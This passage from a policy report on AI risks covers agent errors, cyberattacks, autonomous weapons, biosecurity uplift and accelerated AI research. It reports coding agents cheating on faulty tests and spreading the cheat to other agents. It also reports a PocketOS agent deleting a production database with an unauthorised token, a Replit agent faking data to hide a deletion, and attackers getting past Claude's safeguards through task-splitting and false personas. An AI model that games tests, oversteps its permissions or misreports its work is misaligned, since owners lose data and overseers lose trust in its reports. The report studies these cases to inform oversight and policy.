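The July transcripts can't show how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may have led agents to cheat when they otherwise wouldn't have, or it may only have connected agents that were already trying to.

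An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding which agents see a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

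Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected cheat gives much less permission but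 still shows how to pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

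These results make it more likely that OpenAI's agents influenced one another to misbehave in July, since many of them also faced tasks with no honest solution. But cheating to pass a faulty programming test is very different from attacking a company. Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this influence, at least in simple cases.

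The gap between 7% and 94% is the most important result for anyone who tests agents, because testing them only one at a time could miss nearly all of the problem. Timing also matters. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers examined the claim in October and tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling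 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict, because a risk that is low because models are not yet capable enough will not stay low as they improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might be better at covert action than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. July's finding of low risk may not hold for long if AI progress speeds up as much as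 Anthropic expects.

The review is also compatible with Cotra's alarm, because METR judged July's models, while Cotra was forecasting what models would be able to do about half a year later.

### Reporting, investigation and shutdown

Both readings support compulsory incident reporting. If the breach was an accident, engineers elsewhere need to know what failed so they can fix it in their own systems. If it was a warning, governments need to know whether later incidents are more serious. The Foundation for American Innovation, which opposes bans on experiments, complains that disclosure by AI developers is still at an early stage and depends on their good faith.

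A reporting law would have to cover internal tests and near misses, because all six attacks came from tests. It would also have to require companies to look for incidents. Anthropic didn't find the January attack by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, after an earlier search had missed it. Full public reports could help attackers or expose trade secrets, but companies could send the details confidentially to a government agency and publish a summary.

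The case for independent investigation is just as strong, and METR's experience shows why it shouldn't depend on a company's invitation. An investigator that needs companies' goodwill has a reason to soften its findings, and METR admits to feeling that pressure. A public body with legal powers, like those that investigate air crashes, could choose its own questions and dates. Meanwhile, voluntary terms are improving. For its four incidents, Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to talk to staff about confidential matters. An investigation on those terms might answer the questions about training and wider patterns that METR couldn't answer in its OpenAI investigation.

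A bill on shutting down AI systems, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is more disputed. The incidents offer only limited support for compulsory shutdown, because AISI and OpenAI both had the power to stop their agents. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert. OpenAI also acted on the day of its alert, but by then the agents had been exchanging messages for 11 days, and for most of that time OpenAI didn't know that it needed to stop them.

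Shutdown would matter more in Cotra's scenario, in which a company might believe it had stopped every agent while some kept running undetected. A modest law could require developers to keep a complete list of their running agents and to practise stopping them all. The burden would probably be small, since OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Allowing a government to shut down a model that hospitals and businesses depend on would be a much bigger step, because a mistaken order could do serious harm. A power that covered only models on the market would also have prevented none of the six attacks, which all came from internal tests.

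## Risks whose harms are already occurring: agent errors, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

Autonomous systems also do harm outside tests. Agents have deleted their owners' data, spies have used agents to break into companies, and a drone that apparently selected its own target killed three civilians. No expert survey is needed to establish that such harms happen, but it is much less clear how often they happen and how much AI adds to them.

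### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software to car rental firms. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. Acting on its own, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, it used an access token (a password for software) created for managing internet domains. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion erased the live database and all the backups on the volume in nine seconds.

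The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The car rental firms lost three months of reservations, payments and customer records, according to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but that PocketOS still expected a full reconstruction to take weeks.

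A tired programmer could have made the same mistake, but would probably have needed longer than nine seconds and might have reconsidered while looking for a password that worked. The token's permissions made the rest of the damage possible. The expected loss from an agent's error depends on how likely the error is and how much the agent's permissions allow it to destroy. Only the developer can do much to make errors less likely, but the user can limit the agent's permissions today without knowing anything about the model.

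PocketOS had relied partly on instructions telling the agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

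Something similar happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur testing an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent then made up data that hid the loss, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to change the database.

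In both cases, it is hard to distinguish an ordinary error from an agent exceeding its authority. The PocketOS agent was trying to do its job, but it used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. Engineers may never agree on which label fits, but the distinction hardly matters for prevention.

### Controls that work when an agent disobeys

| Control | What it would have changed at PocketOS | Main weakness |
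|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A token that worked only for domains could not have deleted the volume | Somebody has to know in advance what a task requires |
| Approval step | A person would have seen a request to delete the volume | People who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them |
| Recoverable actions | Railway would have kept the deleted volume for a few days | Nobody can take back a leaked file, and a payment may be hard to reverse |

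Any one of these would probably have turned the disaster into a nuisance. Approval works best when agents need it only for rare and irreversible actions. If the householder in the dishwasher example had to confirm every email, the agent would save little time, and they would soon click "confirm" without looking.

Making actions recoverable also helps when the error began several steps earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems are still bad at recovering from basic errors in long workflows. In March 2026, for example, a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's live database while cleaning up duplicate records it had created, according to AI Eng Simplified. A person approving each step might have seen nothing odd about removing duplicates.

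The remaining dispute is about who should pay for such controls, and for the damage when they are missing. PocketOS calls the failure systemic. The model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company and PocketOS itself could each have prevented it. It seems best to start with the hosting company, because a delay before permanent deletion protects all its customers, whichever agent or person deletes the data.

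### Counting failures

These three deletions happened within ten months of one another, but that is little evidence of how common such deletions are. The public knows about the one at PocketOS because Crane described it in a post that drew 4.5 million views. A firm that quietly restored its database would not have appeared in any count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but AI writes its summaries, and a list of incidents can't show how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

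A company can use an agent for many tasks without a disaster and still face a substantial risk of one. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A clean record over 1,000 tasks therefore rules out only rates above 0.3%. At that rate, a company running 200 such tasks a day would have a disaster about every two days. It would need a far longer record before trusting an agent with a database that could not be restored.

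Hosting companies could supply better figures fairly cheaply by recording how many deletion requests come from agents and how many of those the customer later asks to reverse. Regulators and insurers would then have a rate for at least one kind of error.

### A spying campaign that agents mostly ran

Unlike these errors, cyberattacks are meant to cause harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

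According to MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues methods of attack, the campaign's operators broke each attack into small tasks and adopted false personas to get past Claude's safeguards. The agents then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for flaws and exploited them, collected passwords, moved from one machine to the next, and analysed and copied out the data.

According to The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group*, Anthropic found that AI did 80–90% of the work in the campaign. If human labour was the bottleneck, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks with that help. But the share of work can mislead as a measure, because an agent may perform thousands of trivial steps while a person makes the few choices that decide the outcome.

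Two parts of the account are less certain than the headlines suggested. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE writes only of a "likely China nexus". Most public information about the campaign also comes from Anthropic, which sells the product that the attackers used and has an interest in showing that it is powerful and that the company polices it well. This is a reason to want the victims or a government to publish what they found, though not a reason to doubt that the campaign happened.

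The marginal risk is harder to judge. A state-backed group presumably had skilled hackers already, so AI may have increased the number of its targets more than the quality of its attacks. A small criminal gang without skilled hackers could gain much more. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, but it comes largely from security analyses by AI companies. Those analyses can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

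After discovering the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added classifiers that flag suspicious use, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. These measures came too late for the organisations whose systems the group had already entered. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked further attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, Veiga reported.

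### Mythos and the difference between finding and exploiting

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, and found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

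For example, a program might crash when given a file name longer than it expects. Noticing this is enough to find the flaw, but exploiting it requires a file name that makes the program run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Writing one can take an expert days or weeks.

Attackers often don't need to find a flaw themselves, because when a software maker releases an update that fixes one, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after their release. If attackers need 14 days to write a working exploit, the hospital is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the 14 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. A model that is better at exploiting flaws but not at finding them therefore does most harm to organisations that are slow to update. Defenders also benefit, because a working exploit proves that a flaw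 is serious and helps them decide what to fix first.

Epoch AI's figure also suggests that a restriction of this kind could last about seven months. If the trend continued, other leading developers' models would have reached the same level by about November 2026. But in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of about two months.

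### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack a system with those needed to defend it. Attackers have a built-in advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. If a program has 20 exploitable flaws and the defender's tools have a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per flaw, it rises to about 82%.

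But an attacker still has to find whatever the defender missed. If both use the same model in similar ways, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first and fixes them leaves the attacker little to discover. This is the best argument for Project Glasswing, and it works only if the defender does go first and the fixes reach everyone who runs the software. A bank's security team can probably install them within days, but a rural hospital may not have a security team.

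Supporters of restricted access can point out that GTG-1002 needed only an ordinary commercial product. Refusing dangerous requests one at a time is also a weak safeguard against its methods, since "check this server for open ports" is a normal request from a security engineer. A company that knows who its customers are and reviews all of an account's activity over several days has a much better chance of noticing an attack.

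People who favor giving defenders capable models reply that restrictions bind only those who accept them. A state can train its own model or download an open-weight one, while a model may refuse to help defenders who haven't been approved, as happened to Hugging Face's staff in July.

Both arguments support a short restriction better than a long one. A delay of a few months gives the makers of widely used software time to fix the worst flaws. After that, the case for denying defenders access weakens as rival models catch up. Spending public money to install those fixes in hospitals, schools and power companies would do at least as much good as another month of restriction, and would also help against agents that attack without instruction.

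### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. A person decides to launch the weapon but probably won't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Many drones in Ukraine fall just short of this definition because an operator picks the target before the software locks onto it in the last stage of flight.

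An autonomous weapon may misidentify a tractor as a tank, or identify a tank correctly and fire even though a family is standing beside it. If the weapon has no radio link, nobody can stop its attack. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals.

The best-documented case so far took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence:

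- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals.
- Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The data on the module were not encrypted. Experts found images of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

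The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby before reaching a petrol station. An operator had apparently sent it to the station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the incident the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

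The evidence for autonomy is fairly good, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is also uncertain how much the autonomy contributed to the deaths. A person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and a remotely piloted drone could have killed the same people, or more if it had reached the tank.

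Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Syzov, 2026) retells what a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a trial held near Bakhmut roughly two years before. The drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. Developers later reported destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. No operator was watching after the link was lost, so it is hard to be sure what killed the soldiers.

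Even people who want to regulate autonomous weapons differ on how far they have spread. The ICRC writes of "widespread development and use". Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say the weapons have been used in select instances but not rolled out widely. The accounts may differ partly because the ICRC's phrase includes development, which is certainly widespread, and partly because armies have little reason to publish figures.

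Limits on frontier models would do little to reduce these harms. A drone that recognises propane tanks runs on a cheap computer, and training its software takes far less computation than the laws' thresholds. Export controls are also hard to enforce. Nvidia says that it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and the company can't track each device.

### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

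The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

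Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November it still said that countries would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. (Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.)

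Under the final decision, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only then whether it is binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The decision commits members to producing a text, which they had not managed before. But they must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding version in 2028 as well.

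Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

### Law and military advantage

None of these governments argued that the weapons are hypothetical. Russia says that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, already covers them, and that any talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. It largely wants each state to set its own controls in line with that law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

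The Zaporizhzhia attack gives Russia's argument some support but does little to help Russia, because whoever sent the drone there broke a decades-old rule if the petrol station was a civilian object. Existing law gives less guidance in other cases. For example, a commander might send a drone to patrol ten square kilometres for six hours and attack any military lorry. The order may be lawful when given, but if a lorry parks beside a school four hours later, nobody is in a position to judge whether the attack is still acceptable.

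The ICRC's proposal would address that gap by prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. If a weapon were limited to 20 minutes and one empty field, the commander's judgement would still be nearly up to date when it fired. Such rules would also apply before anyone had died, whereas the existing law on attacks mostly leads to disputes afterwards about who was responsible.

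Autonomy appeals to armies because an autonomous weapon doesn't need a radio link that an enemy could jam. This makes the ICRC's main precedent, the convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, less encouraging. The ban came before the lasers were in wide use, and armies gave up little by accepting it. A country that renounces autonomous drones while its opponent keeps them may be at a military disadvantage.

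Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code only because Russia had left it unencrypted. A treaty could require each weapon to keep a record of how it chose its target, but a government that cheated would presumably falsify the record.

Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since most countries joined it without Russia, China or the United States. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack, so governments can abandon even an established ban when they think they need the weapon.

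Governments can limit what their own forces do without waiting for a treaty. The American preference for national controls would be more persuasive if the United States published controls as specific as the ICRC's, with maximum areas and durations. It will soon need such controls anyway, because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to an internal memo that DefenseScoop described in December 2026, the Pentagon aims to have the command operating by October 2027, before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their text.

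## Severe risks not yet realised: biological weapons and automated AI research

No publicly known biological attack has depended on AI, and people still direct the research that produces new AI models. Governments therefore can't estimate either risk by counting past disasters, but they can divide the path to each harm into steps and find out how much AI helps with each one.

### Measuring an attack one stage at a time

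To make and use a biological weapon, a person needs the knowledge, the materials and equipment, the practical skill to produce a working pathogen, and a way to spread it. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge from 90% to 99%, the attempt becomes only a tenth more likely to succeed. If AI instead raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 10%, the attempt becomes twice as likely to succeed. Researchers therefore learn most by testing the stage where most people would fail.

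Researchers testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes, and they can't test some stages at all. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage also gives only the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If AI made more people willing to try, the risk would rise even if no stage became easier.

### What AI does for a novice

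Early studies were reassuring. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a slight, statistically insignificant improvement over internet access. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

Later models help novices much more, at least on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments questions and programming tasks from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Some used language models from mid-2025 and others used only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The widely quoted figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds.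 Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI gave no advantage on a task where everyone received the key scientific paper, so it may help partly by finding the right source.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial of laboratory work with 153 novices. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a pathogen. Four of the 77 people with AI and the internet (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

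People with AI did get further in most tasks before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

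*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) makes the result less reassuring. It examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, 56 people with AI had apparently chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was 41%, not 21%. Those people may have been more skilful than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

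*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial fits this fairly well. More than half of each group learned to keep cells alive, but only nine of the 153 people completed the central tasks. Lack of experience stopped most novices during the eight weeks, though a determined novice might overcome it within a year.

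Automation could also replace some of that skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Nobody has shown that AutoDNA would help a novice do anything dangerous.

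### Why companies added safeguards without proof

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out this risk is a much weaker finding than proof that the models would provide such help.

The companies had good reason not to wait for proof, because small trials can easily miss a real effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Even the trial with 153 people was too small, because far fewer participants succeeded than its designers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, so a company that removed its safeguards after such a result would be relying on a test that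 would probably have missed the effect.

The possible losses are also very unequal, because a missing safeguard could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one blocks some legitimate questions from biologists and the company can remove it later.

It is less clear how well the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure may overstate the safeguards' weakness, because only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections, and many test questions may not have looked dangerous enough to block. The laboratory trial can't resolve this because its models had no safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

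### Guarding the model or guarding the materials

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Reflection, an AI company, compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in a small planning exercise without laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but notes that the study was not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with existing ones shows what its release would add. But if ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, the risk grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level, even though no single release looks dangerous when compared only with the one before it.

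In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may make some information easier to get, but say an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how. In addition to controls on orders and materials, they suggest asking trusted experts to use AI to look for gaps. Supporters of safeguards on models reply that some materials and equipment have so many ordinary uses that nobody can guard them all.

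A simple calculation helps to compare the two approaches. Let *b* be the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and let AI multiply that chance by *u*. A perfect safeguard on every model would reduce the chance from *ub* to *b*. A control on materials that stops a share *s* of attempts would reduce it to (1 − *s*)*ub*. The control on materials therefore does more good whenever

*s* > 1 − 1/*u*.

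If *u* is 1.4, as in the laboratory trial's central estimate, a control on materials has to stop about 30% of attempts to reduce risk more than a perfect safeguard on AI models would. At the trial's upper figure of 2.6, it has to stop about 62%. If future models made success ten times as likely, it would have to stop 90%. So the evidence from 2025 favours controls on materials, but safeguards on models become more valuable as models improve. The two also complement each other, since a person who gets past one may be stopped by the other.

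DNA synthesis screening is the most discussed control of this kind. Under screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. A mandate matters because one supplier's screening offers little protection if another supplier will fill the same order without it. Records would let investigators trace an order after an incident.

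Screening has weaknesses that a law would not remove. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening. Regulators would have to test screening systems regularly against the newest models, because a system that passed in 2025 may not be adequate now. Screening also cannot stop an attacker who does not need to order DNA. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), limits on information and materials may stop lone attackers, but governments mostly have to rely on deterrence against state programmes.

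Even so, the case for mandatory screening is strong, because it doesn't depend on how much AI helps. If *u* is actually 1, screening still reduces the danger from people who don't use AI. For an honest laboratory, screening mostly means some paperwork and an occasional delay. Operators of automated laboratories should probably screen their customers' requests in the same way.

### How research could speed itself up

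Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could lead to recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months, but that experts disagree considerably.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and each model cuts the time needed for its successor by a quarter. The next three models take 9, about 7 and about 5 months, so four generations take about 33 months instead of 48. But research usually gets harder as people use up the easiest ideas. If each generation requires a third more work than the one before, the two effects cancel out (0.75 × 4/3 = 1), and every generation still takes 12 months. Much of the disagreement over an "intelligence explosion" is about which effect is stronger.

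A faster cycle leaves less time for checks. A three-month outside review takes up a quarter of a 12-month cycle but more than half of a five-month one. Legislatures and courts would also have less time to act.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that automation also has a benefit, because an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and help build defences. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, safety researchers would have less time before each new model but would get as much done.

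### How fast research is moving at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. It estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

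The main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. Progress has almost certainly sped up, but the estimate that its pace roughly doubled is uncertain, and the share due to AI is even less certain.

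Readers can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Five days after publication, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research.

OpenAI instead measures the share of research tasks that agents complete without help. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

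The doubling may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they began to hand over harder tasks, as OpenAI says they have, the figure would understate the improvement. Testing agents on the same set of tasks every few months would separate improvement in the agents from changes in task choice.

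Speeding up individual tasks also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, commenters point out that the work AI doesn't speed up becomes the bottleneck. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, as long as before, so the researcher becomes less than twice as productive. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggest.

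### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Deciding which experiments to run and inventing new methods may be bottlenecks in automating AI research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon. In the first tests by STABL, Kapoor and Narayanan's research organisation, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which is consistent with METR's finding.

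This is consistent with METR's estimate of the acceleration, because agents can speed up research a great deal by taking over routine work while people supply the ideas.

It is unclear whether the acceleration will continue. If people still have to supply the important ideas, their number and speed limit how fast research can go. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

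Evaluators could measure both abilities directly. To test how well a model chooses experiments, they could have it design the experiments and draw the conclusions, with the same coding agent running the experiments in every trial. To test invention, they could ask a model to match a recent human method too new for it to know about. Passing the second test would be a good early warning.

### From faster research to loss of control

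| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents do more of the research | Measured at OpenAI |
| Models improve faster | Measured at Anthropic, with a wide range |
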